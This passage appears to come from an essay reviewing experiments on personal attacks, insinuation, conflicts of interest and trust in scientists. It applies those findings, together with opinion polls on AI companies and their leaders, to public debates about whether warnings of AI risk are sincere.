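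A disguise may also help an attack on motives less. The pupils who rated disguised threats 4.39 rated open attacks on motives 4.33, which is already in the middle of the scale. If a disguise only makes people unsure about something they would otherwise reject, it would add little here. If it adds about a point to whatever the open version would score, as it did in two of the three experiments on threats and appeals to consequences, a disguised attack on motives would do about as well as an ordinary sound reply, which the same pupils rated 5.17. The existing data fit both possibilities. A disguise could help more in a discussion that listeners regard as scientific, because the Dutch pupils usually rated open attacks on motives lower there.

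It can be hard to tell whether a remark is a disguised attack. When Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to stop pretending that METR was independent, he was challenging a claim to authority. Amodei had recommended METR as an outside evaluator, so its independence was a fair subject, although Sacks still owed his readers some evidence. If METR had only published test results that anyone could repeat, and Sacks had replied the same way, he would have been attacking an authority that the results didn't depend on.

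### Insinuation

Critics can also leave the accusation unsaid. An insinuation is a negative remark that listeners have to infer, so the speaker can deny having meant it. *Insinuated vs Asserted Ad Hominem* (De Oliveira Fernandes and Oswald, 2024) opens with an example from a 2016 rally. Donald Trump said that nothing could be done if Hillary Clinton got to pick her judges, then added that maybe there was something the "Second Amendment people", meaning gun-rights supporters, could do. When others accused him of hinting that gun-rights supporters should shoot her, he said he had meant that they should vote for him.

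Sacks came close to insinuation when he told his podcast audience that there was "an agenda" behind Anthropic's warnings without saying what it was. Months later, he openly accused the company of regulatory capture.

De Oliveira Fernandes and Oswald studied how much each approach hurts the critic. They recruited 50 native English speakers online and gave them 39 short dialogues. In one, Andrew and Boris are at a car show, and Andrew says that a certain brand is the most reliable. Boris replies that he thinks Andrew is wrong, then either attacks Andrew openly, insinuates the same attack, or gives an ordinary reason without attacking anyone. Each participant saw only one version of each dialogue but saw all three kinds of reply across the set.

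The participants then rated the ability, benevolence and integrity of the person who had replied, each on a scale from 0 to 10. These qualities correspond closely to the three parts of epistemic trustworthiness, but here the ratings measure trust in the critic, not in the target.

| Trust in the critic (0 to 10) | Open attack | Insinuated attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 3.35 | 3.73 | 6.17 |
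| Benevolence | 2.47 | 3.06 | 5.52 |
| Integrity | 3.20 | 3.78 | 6.05 |

Participants trusted critics who insinuated an attack slightly more than critics who made it openly, and all three differences were statistically significant. But both kinds of attack made critics seem less benevolent. An open attack lowered the critic's benevolence rating by 3.05 points compared with an ordinary reason, and insinuating it instead reduced that drop by only 0.59 points, or about a fifth. This suggests that critics who want to seem well-meaning do better to avoid attacking the other person's character at all.

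Hinting might help the critic more in public debates about AI than it did in these dialogues. Here the critic always attacked the person he was talking to, which seems confrontational even when he only hints. De Oliveira Fernandes and Oswald suspect that insinuation would work better against someone absent, and most people who question the motives of AI risk researchers do so in front of an audience when the researchers aren't there. The comparison with ordinary reasons may also exaggerate how much an attack makes the critic seem less able, because a critic who says something informative about cars also shows that he knows about cars.

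That experiment was the fourth in a series, and the first three are more informative about persuasion. In the first, participants judged how well the attack supported the critic's disagreement, and it made no difference whether he had asserted or insinuated it. In the second, participants found the disagreement more persuasive when it was backed by an insinuation than by an open attack, but the experimenters had not defined persuasiveness, and they suspect that participants were judging whether the reply was adequate. The third measured whether people agreed with the critic or with the person he attacked, and open and insinuated attacks again had the same effect.

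A closer look at the earlier data suggested that insinuation helped only, or mainly, when the attack was fallacious, which would make sense if vagueness hides a bad argument. *Are Insinuated Ad Hominem Arguments Rhetorically Effective?* (2025) tested this idea in four new preregistered experiments and did not confirm it. Insinuation again made critics seem more trustworthy overall, and this did not depend on whether the attack was fallacious. It did not consistently make the attack more persuasive and sometimes weakened the case for disagreeing. People also preferred valid arguments to fallacious ones, both as support for the disagreement and when they judged the critic.

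In two of the new experiments, the critic attacked the other speaker's character instead of his expertise. The critic might say openly, "I've always thought you were influenced by advertisements", or insinuate it by remarking that some people really seem to be. These attacks are closer to the charges against AI risk researchers than anything in the experiments on disguised questions, because the critic alleges that something other than the facts has shaped a person's opinion. They still aren't quite attacks on motives, since a person gains nothing by believing an advertisement, whereas critics say that AI risk researchers gain money or influence from their warnings.

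These results suggest that hinting about donors is safer for a critic than accusing the researcher outright. He will probably lose a little less of the audience's trust, and if she protests, he can say that he never mentioned her. But there is little evidence in the experiments that hinting will win more people to his side.

### Metaphors and labels

A critic can also choose between metaphorical and literal wording for an attack. Ervas and Mosca (2024), in *An Experimental Study on the Evaluation of Metaphorical Ad Hominem Arguments*, gave 40 Italian speakers 24 short arguments that dismissed a claim because of who had made it. In one, a friend says that friendships last a lifetime, but the friend is a harpy, so friendships do not last a lifetime. Other versions replaced "harpy" with an unfamiliar metaphor ("grater") or a literal description ("unpleasant"), and some arguments used flattering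 descriptions instead.

Ervas and Mosca had expected familiar, negative metaphors to persuade best, because people hardly notice a familiar metaphor and tend to react more strongly to bad things than to good ones. They were right only about familiarity. Arguments with familiar and positive metaphors were more persuasive than those with novel and negative ones, and a negative metaphor helped readers spot the fallacy. However, participants also described the arguments with familiar metaphors as more ambiguous and less convincing.

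"Fear-mongering", the word Sacks used about Anthropic, contains a metaphor of this kind, because a monger is a trader. The metaphor is so familiar that few people will notice it, which should help him, but the word is plainly hostile, which might make listeners wary. Calling the same people "missionaries" or "idealists" would sound kinder while still implying that their faith had overridden their judgment. Whether that would work better is a guess, because the flattering arguments in the experiment were peculiar. One was that nobody should think for themselves because a grandmother who recommends it is "a support", and no one debating AI safety is likely to argue like that.

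## Do attacks on motives make people believe scientists less?

Attacks on motives can make people believe scientists less. When readers know nothing about a subject and take the accusation as true, learning that a scientist has a conflict of interest weakens their belief in a claim about as much as learning that the research is flawed. The effect looks smaller when the accusation comes from a stranger in a comment section. Readers then think worse of the researchers' integrity, but there is little sign that they change their minds about the science.

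### Conflicts of interest compared with flawed research

In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (2018), Barnes, Johnston and colleagues asked 439 American students, and later 199 American adults from 39 states, to judge short scientific claims. Everyone read 24 claims, half of them included only to hide the experiment's purpose. The other 12 were about medicine, energy or the climate, and were either invented or so obscure that hardly anyone could already have had an opinion. In one, a Dr Martinez at the University of Oklahoma says that a chemical in Gold Bond foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers.

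Participants saw six of these 12 claims alone and six with an extra sentence, each of a different kind. They rated every claim from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose) and were told to judge whether it was true, ignoring their opinion of the scientist. Barnes and colleagues then compared each rating with the average for the same claim presented alone.

| Extra information | What readers learned about Dr Martinez | Fall in support, students | Fall in support, adults |
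|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the research | His study had no control group | 0.63 (d = 0.44) | 0.57 (d = 0.39) |
| Fraud in this research | An ethics committee found that he made up some of the data | 0.70 (d = 0.51) | 0.67 (d = 0.50) |
| Fraud in earlier research | The committee found made-up data in an older paper | 0.79 (d = 0.58) | 0.93 (d = 0.65) |
| Conflict of interest | The powder's maker has paid him as a consultant for over eight years | 0.59 (d = 0.41) | 0.83 (d = 0.58) |
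| Poor education | His university has a reputation for very low standards | 0.07 (d = 0.05) | 0.07 (d = 0.06) |
| Sloppiness | Many researchers in his field consider him sloppy | 0.15 (d = 0.11) | 0.12 (d = 0.08) |

The first four kinds of information lowered support by a moderate amount, with no reliable differences between them. Higher scores mean less support, so a drop in support of 0.59 would move a claim that averaged 3.03 on its own to 3.62. That is just past the middle of the scale, so a typical reader would go from leaning slightly towards the claim to leaning slightly against it. The two attacks on competence had no statistically significant effect in either group. The adults reacted more strongly to the conflict of interest than the students did, but a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in twenty.

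Barnes and colleagues had expected fraud in the research itself to do the most damage, followed by a flaw in the research, with purely personal attacks some way behind. But fraud in an older paper did at least as much harm as fraud in the paper under discussion. This is strange because invented data invalidate the study they appear in, while an old fraud only makes a new study suspect. If people are extremely sensitive to relevance, as some supporters of the Bayesian account believe, they should have noticed the difference.

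One explanation, from Barnes and colleagues, is that a single serious attack removes most of readers' trust, leaving little for a second to remove. On the Bayesian account, too, an attack on Dr Martinez's word should at worst return readers to having no opinion about foot powder and cancer. If each of the four attacks did that, they would all look equally strong. The experiment would then show that a consultancy was enough to cancel one scientist's word on an unfamiliar subject, a weaker result than "as damaging as fraud". Nobody rated the claims without a scientist's name attached, so we can't tell where readers would have started.

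### Why competence mattered less

Barnes and colleagues think the pattern has to do with integrity. Fraud and conflicts of interest cast doubt on a scientist's integrity and benevolence, while a poor degree and a reputation for sloppiness cast doubt only on ability. Perhaps people care more about whether scientists are honest than whether they are good at their jobs.

This makes some sense. A sloppy researcher may overstate or understate the benefits of foot powder, and a reader can't tell which. A consultant is likely to err in his client's favour, so the reader knows which way to correct.

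But the experiment can't confirm the explanation, because participants rated only the claims, not the scientist's integrity. Some attacks also cited specific facts, such as an ethics committee's finding or an eight-year contract, while "a reputation for very low standards" is gossip. A fairer test would have compared the consultancy with a proven failure of competence, such as several papers retracted for arithmetic errors. The experiment also called every scientist "Dr", so it didn't test the accusation that a speaker has no relevant training. It therefore doesn't show that remarks about AI risk researchers' qualifications are harmless.

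A scientist can also seem biased without seeming dishonest. Courthouse News describes research that treats bias as separate from trustworthiness and expertise. One of the researchers, Laura Wallace, gives the example of a grandmother who says her grandson is the best soccer player around. Most people would think she was honest and still not believe her. Readers may have seen Dr Martinez the same way, as someone who sincerely overrates a product because he has spent eight years around the people who sell it. A critic of AI risk researchers could therefore make people doubt their claims without persuading anyone that they are liars.

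### From foot powder to AI

The experiment gave the critic several advantages he would lack in a real dispute. The questionnaire stated the conflict of interest as a fact, without attributing it to an opponent. Dr Martinez could not reply, for instance by saying that he had found the effect before the company hired him. A reply might well have helped, since readers who lose confidence in a news article because of a critical comment can regain it when another user replies, according to *Comments and Credibility*.

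Readers, like Oaksford and Hahn's investor, also had no other information to judge by. Someone who has read about AI for years, or used it every day at work, has other reasons to believe or disbelieve a warning. The moderate effects in the table are therefore most relevant to people hearing about AI risk for the first time.

The conflict of interest in the experiment also differs from that of AI risk researchers. Dr Martinez took money from a company and praised its product, as does a scientist at an AI company who says its models are safe. If a scientist at the same company warns that its models may be catastrophic, a critic has to add a theory about advertising or regulatory capture to explain the warning by the money. Nonprofit researchers are somewhere in between, because their donors pay people who find danger but have no product to sell. If extra steps make an accusation weaker, which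 seems likely, the experiment overestimates how much accusations of self-interest harm AI risk researchers, and is a better guide to how much they harm the industry's optimists.

Two other doubts are less serious. The first is that participants may not have understood why a missing control group matters, which would make the personal attacks look more effective than they are when compared with flawed research. Barnes and colleagues reply that the questionnaire presented such problems as flaws, and that even adolescents can spot them in other experiments. The second is that any extra sentence might have lowered the ratings. This seems unlikely, because the sentences about sloppiness and poor education were just as unfriendly and barely changed the ratings.

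The audience may matter more. Barnes and colleagues mention a study in which scientists said they judged a researcher's credibility much more by methods than by funding source. Scientists may be harder to sway with talk of money, or they may have given the respectable answer when asked what influences them.

### Accusations from strangers online

Gierth and Bromme (2019), in *Attacking science on social media*, ran two experiments in which the attack came from another reader. The participants, 144 in the first and 160 in the second, were mostly German university students in their early twenties. They saw screenshots of Facebook posts, each reporting a finding about homeopathy, genetically modified food, crime by refugees or childhood vaccination. A comment below each post said that nobody could take the study seriously and gave one of four reasons: the researchers were incompetent, they had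 a conflict of interest, the methods were unsuitable, or the subject was too complex for such a claim. Under the homeopathy post, the conflict-of-interest comment said that many of these researchers get grants from the pharmaceutical industry. In the second experiment, the commenters were scientists themselves, with "Dr" before their names.

In both experiments, participants rated the researchers' integrity lowest after the comment about motives. Which comment they read didn't affect how they rated the researchers' expertise or how much they agreed with the finding. The result for integrity is not very firm, because in each experiment the comment about motives did reliably more harm than only one other comment. In the first experiment that was the comment about incompetence, and the difference came mainly from the post on vaccination. In the second it was the comment about methods.

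The table shows how much each factor improved a statistical prediction of people's answers in Gierth and Bromme's first and second experiments. The measure is chi-square, and a larger number means a bigger improvement. Gierth and Bromme don't give effect sizes such as Cohen's d.

| Judgment | Opinion of the topic beforehand | Kind of comment |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the finding | 287.5 and 282.0 | 1.9 and 2.0 (neither significant) |
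| Credibility of the finding | 164.8 and 163.2 | 4.6 (not significant) and 9.4 |
| Researchers' expertise | 94.5 and 78.1 | 5.7 and 1.0 (neither significant) |
| Researchers' integrity | 140.4 and 92.0 | 11.4 and 7.8 |
| Researchers' benevolence | 140.7 and 108.1 | 8.4 and 12.8 |

Readers' existing views on vaccines or refugees mattered far more than anything in the comment. Even their judgment of the researchers' integrity depended mostly on whether they liked the conclusion. The same is probably true of AI, where readers who think the danger is imaginary would distrust the people who warn of it even if no critic attacked their motives.

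Every post had a hostile comment, so these experiments can't show whether the comments lowered belief, only that one kind lowered it no more than another. If a conflict of interest hurts a claim and incompetence doesn't, as with the foot powder, people should have agreed less with a finding after the comment about motives than after the one about incompetence, but they didn't. Gierth and Bromme suggest that this is because the comments were vague and were only somebody's opinion. An unsupported remark on social media about who funds AI safety has both weaknesses.

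Readers also agreed more with accusations about motives when the post was about vaccination or homeopathy than when it was about refugees or genetically modified food. Gierth and Bromme think this may be because Germans have heard a lot about the pharmaceutical industry's influence on health care. AI companies are at least as rich and visible as drug companies, so readers may find it easy to believe that money is behind what an Anthropic employee says. They might be less convinced by a charge of political or ideological motives.

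Readers agreed most with the comment that called the subject too complex. They also rated the finding least credible when a scientist made this comment, although the ratings were reliably lower only than those after the comment about incompetence. A critic who says that nobody can predict what future AI will do may therefore persuade more people than one who talks about donors. Abbass's remark that percentages for catastrophe are "absolutely unscientific" is an objection of this kind, and it also has the advantage of addressing the subject.

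### Anger and insults

A comment that only rejects what a scientist says may not make people believe the scientist less, even if the comment is angry. In the summer of 2022, 301 Germans read posts about long COVID by invented experts, with one comment under each post. The comment was either neutral or denied, calmly or angrily, that the illness was real. On average, neither kind of denial significantly lowered the credibility of the posts or trust in the experts.

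How the experts argued may have made some difference. When they cited research, readers rated their integrity at 5.80 out of 7 after an angry comment and 5.40 after a neutral one, possibly because the anger made readers side with them. When they told a personal story, readers rated their integrity at only 5.43 after an angry comment. These differences were barely significant, and the comments attacked the diagnosis, not anyone's motives. Still, the differences give AI risk researchers a small reason to cite test results rather than anecdotes when they expect hostility.

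Insulting a scientist lowers trust in that scientist. Egelhofer, Seeger and Binder, in *The effects of witnessing harassment of scientists on public perceptions of science*, showed 1,246 Germans two posts by invented scientists. Half the participants also saw abusive comments, which asked what fake university the scientist had attended or said that anyone so ugly should not have an account. Trust in the scientists was 3.39 out of 5 among people who saw the abuse and 3.65 among those who saw no comments (d = 0.32). The difference was larger among people who already saw academics as an elite opposed to ordinary people.

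However, the abuse did not make participants believe the scientists less. They read afterwards that one of the scientists had said that rising carbon dioxide levels threaten human nutrition. Those who had seen the abuse agreed with this slightly more than the others did (3.35 against 3.27), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The abuse may have had no effect on belief because the claim came later and had nothing to do with the insults. Still, the result is a reason not to treat trust and belief as the same thing. A critic can damage a researcher's reputation, and the researcher may suffer for it, even if the audience's views about AI don't change.

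Comment sections also represent public opinion poorly, because commenters often have something to defend. Nauroth, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2015), in *Social Identity Threat Motivates Science-Discrediting Online Comments*, found that the more strongly people identified as gamers, the more likely they were to publicly discredit studies linking violent video games to aggression. Engineers who are proud of building AI could well respond the same way to warnings about it.

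### Funding without a critic

People often discount research because of who paid for it, even without a critic prompting them. *Beware of vested interests* (Gierth and Bromme, 2020) cites large surveys in Germany, Sweden and Australia in which people found research less credible if it was privately funded or carried out by a company. In experiments by other researchers, people saw scientists who worked as lobbyists as less honest, less well-meaning and more manipulative than publicly funded scientists.

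Most Americans trust scientists but doubt their independence. *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress* describes a February 2023 survey in which 84 percent were at least somewhat confident that scientists give the public trustworthy information, but 70 percent thought scientists would not publish a study that ran counter to the interests of the organisation behind it. Someone who accuses an AI company's researchers of protecting their employer is therefore repeating what most of this audience already believes, which makes the accusation easy to accept but limits how much further it can lower trust. The same belief should make a company's embarrassing findings about its own models somewhat more credible, since most people would not have expected to see them published.

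Studies of specialists have had mixed results. In *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility*, Lacasse and Leo (2011) asked practising clinicians to read about an invented antidepressant study. The clinicians found it less credible when it disclosed several conflicts of interest than when it disclosed none. But in another experiment, psychiatrists found an invented drug trial equally credible whether or not it disclosed industry funding, though they were more suspicious of trials in which the drug worked. The results may differ because the clinicians read about several conflicts as well as ghostwriting, while the psychiatrists read only about industry funding.

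Economists estimate from surveys that a paper with a conflict of interest is worth 39 percent less to readers than an otherwise identical paper without one. This doesn't mean that readers think such a paper is 39 percent less likely to be right, because the estimate measures value. According to Chicago Booth, the business school, the researchers worry that a general suspicion of conflicts could lead people to discount valuable results even where no bias exists.

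It is hard to know how much of this is about motives. Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess argue in *When Do Sources Persuade?* that research on persuasion almost always takes a source's credibility as given, which risks confusing the effect of credibility with the effects of other things. Telling readers that a scientist works for a drug company may also suggest wealth, secrecy or politics that they dislike. According to *Public perception of scientists*, 40 percent of Americans had a great deal of confidence in the scientific community in 2016, but only 18 percent had as much in major companies. People therefore probably trust an AI company's researcher less than a professor even before anyone mentions the researcher's shares in the company.

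### Suspicion can make people check

Hitchcock defended personal attacks by arguing that they warn an audience to be on its guard. In a 2020 experiment, Gierth and Bromme tested whether people with reason to be suspicious look harder at the evidence.

The experiment used a kind of table that most people misread. Suppose that 98 patients recover on drug A and 49 don't, while 63 recover on drug B and 21 don't. Drug B is better, because three quarters of its patients recover, compared with two thirds of drug A's. But people tend to notice that 98 is the biggest number and choose drug A. The table in the experiment showed the effect of chocolate milk on memory, and participants saw it as part of a debate about banning the drink from school canteens. A man on Twitter cited the table as support for his view, although it showed the opposite. The experiment varied whether he was a university scientist,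 a spokesman for public health insurance or a lobbyist for a chocolate milk company, and whether he argued for or against the drink.

When the lobbyist argued for his company's drink, the odds that people read the table correctly were 2.3 times as high as when he argued against it. For the scientist and the insurance speaker, it made no difference which side they argued. The lobbyist's motive mainly helped people who were good with numbers, who could find the mistake once they had a reason to look for it. When he argued for the drink, people who read the table correctly were more likely than those who misread it to think he meant to deceive his readers.

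The evidence for this is thin, since only 107 people were in the lobbyist groups, but it shows that suspicion can be good for an audience if there is something to check. A researcher with published transcripts might benefit from a remark about her donors if it led a few capable readers to read the transcripts and find that she was right. Readers without the time or skill to check would be left with only the suspicion.

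Only 58 percent of the experiment's 507 participants could say afterwards what the man's job was, and Gierth and Bromme had to exclude the rest. Many readers evidently pay no attention to who is speaking. An attack on motives may make them notice, so that a conflict of interest the researcher had already openly declared influences them only when an opponent brings it up.

### Speaking against one's own interest

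If a speaker is less persuasive when self-interest explains what he says, he should be more persuasive when it doesn't. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes an experiment in which the psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken tested this in 1978. Participants read about a small town whose main employer was polluting the river. The company could change its methods at once and risk financial trouble, or change them slowly and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of protecting the river.

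Some participants learned that the speaker had earlier been associated with industry, and others that he had been associated with environmental groups. His audience was either the company's workers or a group of environmentalists and businesspeople who depended on tourism. The speech was less persuasive when his past or his audience explained his position, and more persuasive when he said the opposite of what people would expect from his past or audience.

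When the speaker had a background in environmental groups, participants thought he was sincere but had a slanted view of the facts, which Wood calls a knowledge bias. When he told environmentalists what they wanted to hear, he seemed insincere, which Wood calls a reporting bias. People who say that an AI risk researcher exaggerates to please her donors are accusing her of a reporting bias, while those who say she has spent too long among believers are accusing her of a knowledge bias. Giving up money or a job helps her only against the accusation of reporting bias.

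Wood lists about ten other studies in which speakers who defied expectations generally, but not always, seemed more honest and persuaded more people. In one 1968 experiment, a speaker who said what listeners expected lost a little credibility but was as persuasive as a speaker about whom they had no expectations.

Later research on what rhetoricians call reluctant testimony suggests that the benefit is limited. Speakers who argued against their own interests were more persuasive than biased speakers, but not significantly more persuasive than neutral ones. In the earlier arithmetic, by contrast, a warning against the speaker's interests was worth three times as much as an impartial one. If listeners don't weigh warnings that way, an employee who resigns from an AI company to warn the public can hope to be believed about as much as a professor with no stake.

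Wood also suggests that defying expectations may not help a speaker whose message is very far from what listeners already think. Listeners believe the lawyer with industrial connections because the river's condition seems the only plausible reason for him to defend it. If he had said that the river would kill everyone in the state, they might have looked for another reason, such as a mental breakdown. Some people will react the same way when a former AI engineer warns of human extinction.

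### How large the effect is and how long it lasts

Barnes's figures for conflicts of interest, a d of 0.41 and 0.58, are not out of line with older research. Barnes, Neumann and Draznin-Nagy (2020), in *Source Related Argumentation Found in Science Websites*, cite a review of many experiments on persuasion, in which differences between speakers accounted for 4.5 percent of the variation in the results. They call this small. But in an experiment with two groups of equal size, it would correspond to a d of about 0.43:

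d = 2 × √(0.045 / 0.955) ≈ 0.43

The review covered all sorts of differences, including whether the speaker was attractive, so the close match is partly luck.

The same article cites a review of research on negative campaigning in politics, which put the effect at a d of only 0.04, a tenth as large. Voters usually know both candidates, have a party of their own, and hear each side attack the other. The quarrel between Sacks and Amodei resembles an election campaign in most of these respects. For people who have followed it, the effect of one more accusation of regulatory capture is probably closer to the smaller figure. The larger figure is more plausible for someone who has never heard of Anthropic and sees the accusation next to the warning.

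Repeated attacks are common in real disputes. Barnes, Neumann and Draznin-Nagy collected 69 web pages about AIDS, climate change, genetically modified food and vaccines, and found hundreds of remarks about whether a source deserved trust. The foot powder experiment gives a reason to think the effects of such remarks don't simply add up, since accusing Dr Martinez of faking the data in the study he relied on had no more effect than pointing out a flaw in it. But participants in that experiment didn't hear the same accusation repeatedly over a long period.

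The experiments on attacks don't show how long the effect lasts, because participants gave their ratings within minutes. The best clue comes from Hovland and Weiss (1951), which found that people at first discounted material from sources they considered untrustworthy, but over time separated the content from its source. A reader who dismisses a warning about AI because a company issued it may still remember the warning a month later, but not that it came from the company.

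This is less likely to help people as well known as Amodei, because every new interview reminds the audience who he is and what his critics say about him. It could help an unknown researcher whose results are better known than she is. Suspicion of one person also doesn't seem to spread easily to a whole profession. In Egelhofer and colleagues' experiment, people who had just seen abuse of two scientists trusted scientists in general about as much as the other participants did (3.71 out of 5, against 3.69). But AI risk researchers are a much smaller group, and critics often accuse them all at once.

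## What is known about audiences for AI risk in particular?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that shows people an attack on the motives of AI risk researchers and then measures whether they believe the researchers less, trust them less or want different policies. The existing evidence is indirect. Opinion polls show what people think of AI scientists and companies, but not why. Experiments on warnings about AI have varied the message, and occasionally the messenger, without adding an attack. Together, the polls and experiments suggest that people will readily believe an AI company's chief executive is greedy, and that many who believe this will still fear AI and want to regulate it.

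### Trust in AI scientists

The best comparison of AI scientists with other scientists comes from surveys of American adults by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers to 13 statements, which respondents rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The surveys covered 1,538 people in November 2023, 1,555 in February 2024 and 1,716 in February 2025. *ASK Trust in Science Surveys 2023* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2024) reports that in the first two surveys, only about half of each sample rated climate scientists or "scientists working on artificial intelligence".

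The table gives average scores for five of the statements. Higher scores are more favourable.

| Quality | AI scientists, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 | Scientists in general, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.83 | 3.91 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.62 | 3.56 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.31 | 3.19 |
| Unbiased in their area | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.24 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.99 | 2.85 |

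Americans think AI scientists are nearly as competent as scientists in general (0.26 points lower) but much less trustworthy (0.59 points lower). An accusation about their motives therefore fits what people already suspect better than an accusation of incompetence does. The ratings barely changed between 2024 and 2025, even though many more people started using AI.

These figures don't measure how people see AI risk researchers. Someone who hears "scientists working on artificial intelligence" probably pictures an engineer building a chatbot, not a critic at a nonprofit. AI scientists also scored lowest on unintended consequences, and a respondent who gives them a low score there agrees with the AI risk researchers. The researchers' warnings may even have caused some of the distrust.

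Walter and colleagues also tested which perceptions of the scientists predicted support for federal funding of AI research. People who thought the scientists credible, prudent and useful were more likely to support it. After controlling for these views, thinking the scientists unbiased made no measurable difference. This is a reason to doubt that making scientists look biased automatically changes the policies people want, although the result concerns funding rather than regulation, and the perceptions overlap.

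### Trust in company leaders

People trust the leaders of AI companies very little. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September, found that 45 percent of Americans did not trust them at all, 29 percent trusted them "not so much" and only 3 percent trusted them a lot. Similarly, three in five people in Britain say they aren't fans of the AI giants, according to Hale (2026), *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*.

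Amodei warns about AI more than most chief executives do, so his ratings might show whether warnings reduce trust in a leader. Two American surveys from 2026 gave conflicting results. One, by CNBC and Generation Lab, asked 1,088 people aged 18 to 34 whom they trusted to act responsibly on AI. About 76 percent distrusted Amodei (Financial Express, *70% young Americans distrust AI’s biggest names*), and 69 percent distrusted OpenAI's Sam Altman (Wilkins, 2026, *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*). The other survey covered 1,566 registered voters of all ages (Veleonis, 2026, *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust*). Amodei's net rating, the share of favourable opinions minus unfavourable ones, was −33, compared with −51 for Altman and −66 for Mark Zuckerberg.

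Young people who had never heard of Amodei may have answered that they didn't trust him. Neither survey can separate the effect of his warnings from the effect of his wealth, his company or his industry. The only executive with a net rating close to zero among the voters was Satya Nadella of Microsoft, at −3, whose company is known mainly for office software.

### What motives people suspect

Pollsters ask whether people trust AI companies much more often than they ask why people don't. When YouGov used an AI program to interview people about AI and let them answer in their own words, 32 percent brought up corporate responsibility, a topic that included worries about profit motives and secrecy. In an August 2026 post quoted in Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026), Amodei called the public's dislike of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and said ordinary people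 always suspect the industry of "cooking up some new way to screw them over".

The most direct question about the motives behind warnings comes from a poll of 2,064 American adults that Public First conducted for Politico on 13–15 September 2026. About half thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it. Only 26 percent thought such statements were marketing meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026), although prominent critics have made that accusation for years.

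This is surprising given the Quinnipiac result. If half of Americans think AI leaders are sincere and 74 percent have little or no trust in them, then at least roughly a quarter must do both, assuming the two polls reached similar people. They may think Amodei is like Wallace's grandmother, who is honest but biased about her grandson's football. They may also believe his warnings but distrust him because he is building AI anyway.

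"Sincere" and "marketing" aren't strict alternatives. Gavin Baker, an investor who has criticised Anthropic, said in September that Amodei was surely sincere in his proposals for regulation, which would also be good for his business in the long term (quoted in Olson 2026, *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*). The reported Politico results also don't cover regulatory capture, the motive that Sacks usually alleges. Someone could believe Amodei isn't advertising and still suspect that he wants rules that hurt his rivals.

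The share who suspected marketing might have been higher a few months earlier. The poll began five days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, during a weekend when four leading companies endorsed a possible pause, and a company that offers to stop work seems less likely to be trying to attract customers.

### Distrust can increase support for regulation

The published results of the Politico poll don't show whether people who think AI companies exaggerate the danger for gain want less regulation, as one might expect. In that poll, 26 percent called the warnings marketing, 48 percent wanted to pause AI development and 31 percent wanted it to continue. With these totals, it is possible that everyone who called the warnings marketing wanted a pause, or that none of them did.

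The Quinnipiac poll allows a firmer conclusion about distrust in general. In it, 86 percent of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 74 percent had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. These two groups must overlap:

74% + 86% − 100% = 60%

So at least 60 percent of Americans both distrust the leaders and support the standards, apart from sampling error. That is about four in five of those who distrust the leaders. Since 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, the same calculation gives at least 47 percent of Americans who share that concern and distrust the leaders, or nearly two-thirds of those who distrust the leaders.

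The overlap shows that most people who distrust AI companies haven't concluded that the danger is invented or that the companies should be left alone. It doesn't prove that distrust makes people want regulation, because those who trust the leaders might support the standards even more. This pattern isn't new. In Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), 82 percent of American voters didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI, and 56 percent supported a federal agency to regulate it, while 14 percent opposed one.

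One reason is that people can distrust a company for different things. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults, 73 percent worried that AI companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. These people think the companies are careless, which makes their products more frightening. If a critic tells them that Anthropic only cares about money, they may well decide that somebody else should inspect its models.

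The charge of regulatory capture is better suited to reducing support for regulation, because it implies that the rules would benefit the company. A listener who accepts it has a reason to oppose whatever Anthropic proposes. That listener might prefer no rules, as Sacks does, or stricter ones that the company didn't write, as many critics of Anthropic's draft bill did.

His choice probably depends on whether he trusts the government to resist the companies. In the Veleonis survey, 58 percent of voters wanted more federal regulation of AI, but 83 percent distrusted Congress to regulate it responsibly, so at least 41 percent held both views. A story about lobbyists writing the law could discourage these voters more than a story about hype would, because they already expect Congress to regulate badly.

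### Experiments on the message

Experimenters can test the accusation that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as bias and misinformation. If it is true, reading about extinction should make people worry less about those harms.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that their subject, but not their style, differed between groups.

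The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. But they didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people rated as more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. The strongest sign of distraction was in the second experiment, where participants rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and the effect didn't appear in the larger third experiment.

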